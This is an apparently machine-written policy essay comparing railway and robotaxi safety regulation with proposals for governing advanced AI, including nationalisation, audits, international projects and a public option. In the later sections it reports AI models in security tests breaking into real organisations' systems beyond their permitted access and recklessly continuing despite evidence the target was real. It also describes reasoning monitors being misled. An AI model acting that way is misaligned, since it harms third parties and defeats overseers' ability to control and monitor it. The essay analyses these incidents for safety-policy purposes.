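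The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more. The new one removes that option, which matters for a fleet whose cars all run the same software. But companies can generally still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. AI developers may often rely on that defence because they can't always predict how their systems will behave.

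Public ownership doesn't remove this liability. A supplier such as Siemens is responsible for its products whether a city or a company buys them, and an operator that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. But the directive covers defective products, not careless operation. If an untrained controller sends a train into an occupied tunnel, liability depends on national law, including any immunity it gives to public bodies.

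### Would prior approval have prevented the failures?

The best argument for railway-style approval is that some robotaxi failures were easy to foresee. For each failure, the table gives a judgment on whether an independent assessor with access to the company's engineering documents would probably have found the problem.

| Failure | Would an assessor have found it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Very likely | The software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the company had no safety plan |
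| Cruise in San Francisco, 2023 | Perhaps | A hazard analysis might have asked what happens if a person is under a car that tries to pull over |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Only if approval covered updates | The fault arrived in a software release years after service began |
| Waymo in construction zones, 2026 | Perhaps | Roadworks are an obvious hazard, but the tests would have needed the right kinds of closure |

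Uber is the clearest case, although it was testing cars and not yet carrying passengers. Railways also test before they have full approval, but on track that the public can't walk onto. Regulators would therefore have to require approval for cars from the first tests on public roads. Smith and Wansley suggest that regulators might have prevented the crash just by asking Uber how it kept its safety drivers attentive.

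Cruise's case shows the danger of relying on permits alone. The company had passed all three of California's permit stages before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Less than two months before that accident, the DMV had made Cruise halve its fleet after a crash with a fire engine. The DMV assessed the company mainly by its record on the road, which couldn't reveal a rare mistake that no car had yet made.

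Opponents of prior approval can point to Waymo's injury record, built under the American system, and to the injuries that a delay would cause. Even a delay at the start, when the fleet was small, would have postponed all later growth unless the company could have made up the lost time.

A regulator that simply applied the highest railway safety standard to whole cars would have banned Waymo's service, which had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected of human drivers. If Waymo's cars average 20 mph, their 271.3 million rider-only miles took about 13.6 million hours. They had three serious-injury crashes in that time, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is at least 20 times the railway standard's limit for one function. Human drivers would be expected to have 58 such crashes over the same distance, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour at the same speed. The comparison is imperfect because the railway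 limit covers dangerous equipment failures, while the car figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

The French principle avoids that mistake by comparing a new system with what people already use. France has extended the principle to automated road transport on predefined routes or in predefined areas, with safety files and independent assessment like those for a metro. No French city appears to have a robotaxi fleet close to the size of Waymo's, but neither do most European cities without such rules, so this is weak evidence that the rules are too strict.

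A comparison with human drivers also needs evidence that a company can't have before it starts operating. An assessor could approve a small fleet based on the hazard analysis and tests, and allow it to grow as its crash record improved. Waymo's Safety Board already works in a similar way, but here someone outside the company would set the limits and could see how often Waymo had wanted to exceed them.

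Railway-style safety approval is hardest to apply to software updates. A metro can keep the same control software for years, while a robotaxi company changes its software often, partly to fix dangerous faults. If every release needed a six-month assessment, the August 2025 update that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses might never have reached the road in that form. But once such a fault was in service, the same requirement would have delayed the November fix. Regulators could let companies install urgent fixes immediately and require independent checks only for larger changes. That rule would be hard to apply to the August release, because it changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and Waymo presumably considered it an improvement.

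## Proposals for who should deploy advanced AI

Like Waymo, the companies that develop the most advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, own their systems, run them for customers and largely judge for themselves when a new version is safe enough to release. Proposals for changing this differ in which of these roles they would take from the company.

| Proposal | Owner | Operator | Regulator |
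|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | The government | The government | Would need a body independent of the project |
| Government project through contracts | Mostly companies | Companies, under government direction | The government, which is also the customer |
| Audits or licences | Companies | Companies | A stronger public agency |
| Government stakes | Companies and the government | Companies | No change |
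| International project | Member countries | A joint organisation | Member countries |
| Public option | Public bodies for some models, companies for the rest | Public bodies for some models, companies for the rest | No change |

Many of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

### A government-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for government leadership in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that AI far more capable than humans would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He argued that no start-up could protect such a system from foreign spies, and that a chief executive should not command it, just as one would not be allowed to command nuclear weapons. He predicted that the US government would start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028.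 He did not expect it to seize the AI companies, which might instead work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with their core researchers at a secure site.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The American government owned the main plants and laboratories of the original Manhattan Project, although contractors such as DuPont ran some of them. The commission's specific proposals were more modest. Congress would fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give AI equipment top priority in its supply system. The companies could keep owning and running their models, and the government could become their main customer.

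In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for public ownership because a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. A secret military project could satisfy the commission, which wants to beat China, without satisfying Ackerman, who wants democratic control.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a government-run project have internal auditors in addition to normal government oversight. A separate team with no role in managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. Another group would prepare for emergencies such as theft of the model or an insider attempt to seize power. These are sensible precautions, but everyone involved would still answer to the government running the project.

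In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects that people have demanded political control of every major new technology, always in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. That history is a fair warning against panic, but it doesn't rebut Aschenbrenner's view that AI differs from earlier technologies because of its military power.

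### One project or several

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared a single Western project with several competing ones in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The comparison covers racing, security and the concentration of power.

Companies that fear losing to a competitor may neglect safety, and a merger would remove the competitor. But competitors also examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Regulation could also slow the race without a merger.

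The effect on China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and gains another six by pooling its companies' computers. It could pause for almost a year at the most dangerous stage and still be first. But if China responds by pooling its own computers and also gains six months, the American lead returns to six months and both countries reach the dangerous stage sooner. Forethought adds that pausing might be politically difficult for a project created to beat China.

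Supporters of a single project can also argue that each extra project adds another chance of a disastrous mistake. If five independent projects each had a 3% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14%. That chance would be lower if the projects used similar methods, because they would tend to fail together. A single project would also lose the benefit of outside critics, and if that raised its own risk from 3% to 14%, merging the projects would not reduce the overall risk.

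Security has a similar trade-off. Thieves mainly want a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has them can run a copy. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought concludes that centralising would probably do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China.

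Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western development of advanced AI in a single project would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very uncertain. Its main worry is that a small group could keep the project's best system for itself, or secretly train it to be loyal to them, and use it to take over the government. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial need to sell its best system to anyone else.

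Anthropic's dispute with the American government suggests what would be lost if the government owned the models it uses. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, describes the company's court fight with the Department of War, which wants to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic objects that these would include killing without human involvement and large-scale surveillance of people in the United States. A separate company can refuse such uses and go to court, but if the department owned the model, only its own staff could refuse.

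Aschenbrenner replies that the American constitution has for decades restrained officials who control terrible weapons, while few comparable rules restrain a company's chief executive. The Anthropic dispute can also support his argument, since voters never chose the company that wants to overrule an elected government. But courts and legislators can restrain a government partly because it depends on many people to carry out its orders. An AI that could replace soldiers and civil servants would weaken that restraint.

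Forethought suggests limiting the rights of a government AI project and letting many companies adapt the project's model and compete to sell access. Those companies would be the operators, and the project would own only the underlying model. Forethought considers even this less reliable than real competition, because a government can reverse its own policy. But if one company was going to dominate anyway, a government project would add less to the concentration of power.

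### Private companies under public rules

Supporters of regulation want several companies to keep deploying advanced AI, but want each one to be required to prove more to outsiders. Anthropic (2026) proposed the most detailed recent plan in June and would have to follow it. The rules would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

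These developers would test for four dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the developer's most capable models and publish its own opinion.

Companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that a public agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. An industry fund could pay the evaluators, which would avoid the weakness in French metro approval, where the applicant usually pays its assessor.

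Anthropic also describes how the agency could act on the results. The agency could seek fines, stop a developer from releasing further models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court and let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. That restriction to listed violations would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the danger, so it might have to leave a model in service even if government scientists had noticed a problem that both the company and the evaluator missed.

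In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill with a narrower power to halt AI models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the bill would let a judge in Washington halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

Ackerman exaggerates in writing scornfully that Anthropic would permit a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. A limit on when a court can block a model does not make smaller harms legal, and Anthropic's June proposal would leave companies open to ordinary lawsuits even if they followed the federal rules. The word "imminent" is a bigger weakness than the number 50, because a model that might help someone build a biological weapon next year could be very dangerous without posing a threat that a judge would call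 imminent.

A company that writes its own rules also has a conflict of interest. The size limits in Anthropic's plan would spare small competitors, which counts against the suspicion that the company wants to keep them out. Anthropic could still benefit if courts had the power to block models but rarely used it.

### Laws in the EU, California and New York

Parts of this approach are already law. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

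| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the strictest duties | Generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, by companies with over $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California |
| Main duties | Test for and reduce serious risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety plan, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety plan, report critical incidents |
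| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Depends on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Specific power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |

None of the three requires a licence before release. The maximum fines differ greatly for a large company. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $47 billion in May. A company of that size earns $1 million, California's largest fine for one violation, in about 11 minutes. Its maximum European fine would be about $1.4 billion.

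The state laws mainly produce information. Published safety plans let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did, and protected whistleblowers may reveal problems missing from its reports. Critics of regulation worry more about the cost. President Trump told TIME (2026) that regulators "can put you out of business" and that the United States was winning. The duties in these laws apply mostly to very large companies, for which a safety plan and a few reports cost little compared with training a model. A government power to delay releases would cost them much more, and the Trump administration has begun to use a similar power.

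### Federal control without a licensing law

In a June 2026 executive order, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order led to a voluntary testing framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it.

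Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls the administration's approach a de facto licensing system. Outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether companies may share those models with foreign governments, and they can't check whether officials treat every company alike. A published law would let a company whose release was held up compare its treatment with a competitor's and challenge the decision in court.

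Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, days after the release of Fable 5. Officials had found that users could bypass the model's safeguards. The government owned no part of Anthropic, so a state evidently doesn't need to own a laboratory to control who uses its products.

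The White House still officially opposes formal regulation. On 29 September it announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### Government stakes in AI companies

Trump has ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories but said he might take shares in them. OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5% in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on top AI companies, payable in stock (Axios, 2026, *Trump*). Industry supporters of a government stake have talked about 1% to 5%.

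A government stake in an AI company is mainly meant to share the profits with the public, but it could make a regulator less willing to act. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. If blocking a dangerous model cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $6 billion on a 2% stake and $150 billion on a 50% stake. An independent fund could hold the shares so that the officials who judge safety were not responsible for the investment, but the politicians who oversee both the fund and those officials would still see the loss.

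Fortune also objects that most of these companies lose money, so buying shares in them could amount to a bailout. Sanders's tax would avoid part of this problem by taking the shares without paying for them.

A small stake can also bring control if it comes with special rights. In 2021 a Chinese state investor took 1% of a main subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and gained a seat on its board. American supporters of a government stake would need to specify whether it included a vote on safety decisions. Without that vote, the company would operate as it did before the government became a part owner.

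### An international project

A national project, public or private, gives one country control over technology that affects everyone. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that a single international body develop the most advanced AI and that member countries ban such work everywhere else. The ban would end the race to build such AI if countries obeyed it. Other proposals are modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 and fund together. A "CERN for AI" would pool money for computers and researchers that no single member could afford.

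Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) favours the model of Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded in 1964 to build and own a worldwide system of communications satellites. It argues that neither CERN nor the Manhattan Project is a close match, because people would use AGI mainly for business rather than science or war.

Members of Intelsat received votes in proportion to their investment. The United States started with about 61% of the votes, but on important decisions it needed the support of members holding at least another 12.5%. The founders adopted temporary rules to begin quickly. Intelsat's first satellite was in orbit less than eight months later, while the permanent agreement took effect only in 1973.

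Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit of such a project comes from its monopoly on developing AGI and from a structure that makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project grows into something like a world government. That possibility strengthens the case for a coalition of democracies, a fixed end date for the first set of rules, and large benefits for countries outside the coalition, with credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

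Forethought supports a monopoly here but has doubts about a single Western project. The difference is that several governments would share control, so a leader who wanted to misuse the system would need foreign partners to agree. Votes would protect those partners only if they also had some physical control. If all the data centres were in the United States, an American president could ignore the agreement and seize them. Members could reduce this danger by spreading the data centres across several countries, or by arranging that no country could run the model without the others' approval.

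A narrower version would restrict only AI's most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and leave companies free to develop the rest. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically possible. It has also proposed that the United States pause frontier development for a month once AI passes agreed thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties. Governments would then agree on rules without first creating a joint laboratory.

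The American government opposes even international control. Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Trump's statement to the United Nations on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Intelsat's model could partly address this opposition, because it let the United States lead and still gave its partners a say. But the United States joined Intelsat partly because satellites need ground stations in other countries to be useful. It would have less reason to share AGI if it believed it could build AGI alone, although it depends on the Netherlands and Taiwan for advanced chips.

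### A public option

Supporters of a public option want publicly owned AI models and computers alongside those of private companies. The Public AI Network, a coalition of researchers and organisations, argues for AI that everyone can use, that is accountable to the public and that remains a public good. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who have written about the idea since 2023, compare it to a public health insurance plan that competes with private insurers. A public developer could decide openly whether to train on copyrighted work, for example, and small businesses could build on its model without depending on a large company.

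Switzerland has gone furthest in doing this. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with published weights, training data and methods. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

Cost is the usual objection. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers by six to estimate the computing used:

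6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is below the European threshold for the strictest duties and about one sixteenth of California's. Schneier and Sanders can reply that a public model only has to be good enough to give people an alternative, just as a public broadcaster doesn't need the largest audience. This argument is convincing for schools or public offices, but customers who need the strongest model would still go to a private company.

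A public option would also do little directly to prevent an accident at a private company, which would still own and operate its models. It may help more indirectly, because engineers who have trained a large model for a public body know what to ask a company that wants to release one. Anthropic likewise proposes that the government become able to do its own evaluations.

Openness becomes a problem if public models catch up with private ones, because a public body that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, however dangerous the model turns out to be. It could withhold the weights and let people use the model through a public service, but outside researchers would then be less able to inspect it.

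## How far the transport evidence applies to advanced AI

Several of these proposals rely on tools that have worked on railways, such as licences, independent assessment and public ownership. These tools work there partly because a metro has a narrow task, can stop when something fails, and has accidents that everyone can see. The table compares metros, robotaxis and advanced AI on six such features.

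| Feature | Driverless metro | Robotaxi | Advanced AI | Closest match for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | One line | Chosen streets and weather | Almost any work on a computer | Driver assistance, a consumer product |
| Known safe state | Stop the train | Usually, stop the car | Switch off the model, if the developer still controls it | Robotaxi, or none once the weights are public |
| Measurable exposure | Passenger-kilometres | Miles | No agreed unit | None |
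| Local and visible harm | Nearly always | Usually | Sometimes neither | None |
| Independent investigator | Accident boards with legal powers | Accident boards and vehicle regulators | Mostly reviewers the developer invites | None |
| Time to learn from small failures | Decades | Years | Months between models | Robotaxi for small harms, none for catastrophes |

### Task, safe state and exposure

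General-purpose AI is like driver assistance in that customers mostly decide where to use it. A railway-style hazard analysis would never be complete for a system that can do almost any work on a computer.

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 illustrate the problem. Its Claude models were taking security tests in which they had to break into a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had never tested a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution. The makers of Yokohama's trains also overlooked a dangerous combination, even though they had only one kind of train to consider. Regulators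 could more easily approve an AI system with a narrow job, such as reading one type of medical scan, the way they approve a metro.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, much as Waymo can stop its cars, but this helps only if somebody notices the danger in time. Each test run in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic found the break-ins by searching its records afterwards. A metro train needs fresh permission to keep moving, but these models could continue until somebody intervened.

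An isolated computer network is AI's closest equivalent to a closed track. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But isolation can fail, as it did in Taichung when a crane fell onto the track. Isolation is also less practical in ordinary use than in tests, because many customers want AI that can reach their email and the internet.

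Accident rates are hard to calculate without a unit like the mile. The first three incidents that Anthropic disclosed involved six of the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, and the total came to seven runs, or about one per 69 million records. The rate fell almost 3,000-fold, although the models had become no safer. The wider search presumably included many records in which a model had no chance to break into anything.

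### Visible harm and time to learn

A metro crash happens in one place, in front of witnesses. Many copies of an AI model work at once, and help that a model gives to a criminal may cause damage months later in another country. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

Metro operators also had time to learn from one another and from their own lines. RATP ran driverless trains on Line 14 for thirteen years before using them to carry passengers on Line 1. AI developers replace their models within months, which means that much of the safety record covers systems customers no longer use.

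Developers can still learn from small failures. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most serious incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulation of that incident, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

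Experience can't establish that a catastrophe is unlikely. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1% a year would take about 300 years without one, by the same arithmetic as for robotaxi deaths. Five similar developers would each need 60 years, and their models would change radically in that time.

### Australia's Robodebt

Public bodies have already automated decisions about people, which resembles many uses of AI more closely than running a train does. One example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments that operated from 2015 to 2019, though it used simple arithmetic rather than advanced AI.

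Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total each employer paid them over a longer period, often a year. According to a statement of agreed facts published by Victoria Legal Aid, the system added up a person's pay for the year and multiplied it by the share of the year they spent on benefits. In effect, it treated their pay as the same every fortnight.

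Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits only in the other 13 fortnights, when they earn nothing. Under simplified rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The employer reports A$26,000 for the whole year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
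| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit received | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Supposed debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| 10% penalty | A$0 | A$585 |

The worker owes nothing but gets a bill for A$6,435. Averaging would have caused no error for someone who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight. But Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, told ANU Reporter that experts had long known that many benefit recipients' earnings vary during the year.

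Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and asked employers for details if necessary. Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three years and left recipients to prove the system wrong. According to the overview of the Royal Commission's report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officials deliberately left a telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online. Some debts went back five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* notes that the department had largely passed the job of checking to the recipients. Tesla also relies on its customers to catch its software's mistakes, although they chose to buy its cars.

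The rollout was far less cautious than Waymo's or the Paris metro's. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected the system to use averaging for most of the rest. In September 2016, officials expanded from a trial of about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week without a proper evaluation. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

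*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission, reports that Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, while Eureka Street reports that the scheme wrongly demanded money from 526,000. Some people went without food and some died by suicide, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The settlement in June 2026 awarded A$475 million to about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, while the wider package of welfare measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

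### What the Royal Commission found

The Commission concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 a document for ministers noted that the scheme would need new legislation, and the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed it. Less than two weeks later, the draft proposal stated that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging.

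By January 2017, newspapers were full of reports of mistaken debts. The Robodebt Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically at that point, but ministers defended it and attacked people who complained. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, while it was facing legal challenges. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, quotes the Commissioner as dismayed that the ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the appeals tribunal had not hindered the scheme.

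One reason was that an official misled the ombudsman. In 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that this official, and another who had misled a different department in 2015, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer them for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. It cleared four other people, including Morrison, who had since been prime minister. Morrison argues that this outcome rejects key findings the Royal Commission made about him (*Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, 2026).

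The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended creating a body to audit automated decisions and releasing the rules and algorithms to independent experts. An expert who had Robodebt's rules could have found the error quickly with simple arithmetic. An AI model that judged benefit claims would be much harder to check, because its weights don't contain rules that a person can read.

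### Why voters did not make officials careful

The Dutch tax authority harmed people in a similar way. Until 2019 it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters when they claimed childcare benefits, and often demanded a whole year's money back over a small paperwork mistake. A risk-scoring model helped choose which claims to check, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the authority's conduct in December 2020, and Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month. Rutte's party won the most seats again in the March election, and he remained prime minister.

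Most voters can imagine being in a metro crash, but few expect to receive a false debt notice. The people who received them under Robodebt were often poor, and each had to deal with what looked like a private dispute about paperwork. Publicity alone didn't protect them, and the scheme continued for almost three years after it became a national story. Ministers could present the scheme as protecting taxpayers from people who had claimed too much, and they had already counted the expected savings in the budget.

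Robodebt also conflicts with the model by Hart and colleagues, in which public managers do too little to cut costs. The officials behaved more like the model's private contractor, pursuing savings even though quality suffered, because ministers wanted savings. Political accountability probably makes officials more careful when the people at risk include many voters whom politicians need. An AI system that decides who gets benefits, visas or parole could harm people who have much less political influence than metro passengers.

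### How Anthropic disclosed its incidents

Private AI developers have a shorter record, and they have published much of it themselves. When Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins in July 2026, it described them as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation, and the company had largely accepted this explanation.

Anthropic withdrew that account in September. Its researchers had rerun parts of the most serious incident, giving Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goals beyond the exercise. It also admitted that its checks before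 release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, meaning behaviour this far from what the developer intends.

Anthropic was much more open than Cruise was after its car dragged a pedestrian. Anthropic told the affected organisations, published the record of the worst case and corrected its earlier statement. But it had to search its own records to find the incidents, and a less careful company could have avoided bad news by not looking. Anthropic's first search also missed a set of records, which it found while preparing material for an outside investigation. That is a good reason for outside investigations even of companies that disclose a lot.

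A public body had a similar failure with the same model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access. The institute disclosed the incident in August. Both the public and private testers had underestimated what the model might do, but these incidents can't show which kind of tester has more accidents.

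In its regular risk report, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it had not noticed for eleven months. Another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses a case in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

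### What outside reviewers could confirm

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed parts of that risk report. Its access increased during the autumn.

| | October review | November reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Harm from misaligned models | AI that speeds up AI research |
| What METR could examine | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report and extensive non-public data |
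| Anthropic's control over the text | Could block or edit it, but removed nothing | Could remove non-public information, and did |
| METR's view of the risk | Low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities | Low, but the models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company's rating but not with much of its reasoning. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading the private version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

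A low risk rating may not last if it depends on a model's limited abilities. The faulty track circuit at Fort Totten seemed harmless until a train stopped in its section. Poor safeguards can similarly look adequate until a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. They could then check claims against internal data, and in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) they disagreed with the company about the warning threshold. But readers can't check most of the evidence behind their wider findings, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid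 helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the missing evidence mattered.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded reviewers to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges also cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

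These objections are strongest when the reviewer and the company disagree. METR can warn the public, but it can't order Anthropic to withdraw a model, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Yet METR's staff can examine problems before an accident, which Metrorail's outside supervisors largely failed to do. A public regulator with the same access and the power to stop a model would be able to examine problems early and act on them even if the company disagreed.

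### Military and intelligence agencies

Public ownership could make outside review harder if the owner were a military or intelligence agency. If the agency classified its accident records, researchers couldn't calculate an accident rate, and voters couldn't punish officials for failures they never heard about. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. American law also bars claims against the government for harm caused by its forces' combat activities in wartime, so the government often faces no threat of damages.

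Military automation has already killed people by mistake. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the Patriot's crew fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot shot down an American navy jet and killed its pilot. Britain published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss, but the British government knew it had lost an aircraft and wanted an explanation. If an AI system chose the wrong target for surveillance or a cyberattack, the victim might never learn who was responsible.

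Secret operators can still be careful. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors on its ships since the 1950s, mostly outside civilian licensing, and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. One office is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, and its director serves for eight years, so a director cannot easily leave problems to a successor. But the navy uses a few reactor designs for one purpose, while a military AI project would have a much less predictable system and might be racing a foreign rival.

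A private developer can also lose the ability to monitor its model once an agency runs it on a secret network. Inspectors with security clearance who answer to the legislature could review such uses, but only if the agency couldn't choose what to show them. Australian officials misled the country's ombudsman even without military secrecy to protect them.

### Which lessons depend on small harms

Important information should be checked against an independent source, whoever owns the system and however large the possible harm. The Washington trains relied on one faulty circuit, and Robodebt relied on averaged pay that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed its most serious incident, because the reasoning described the internet as a simulation and would have misled the monitor too. A monitor that checked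 the network connection directly would not have had this weakness.

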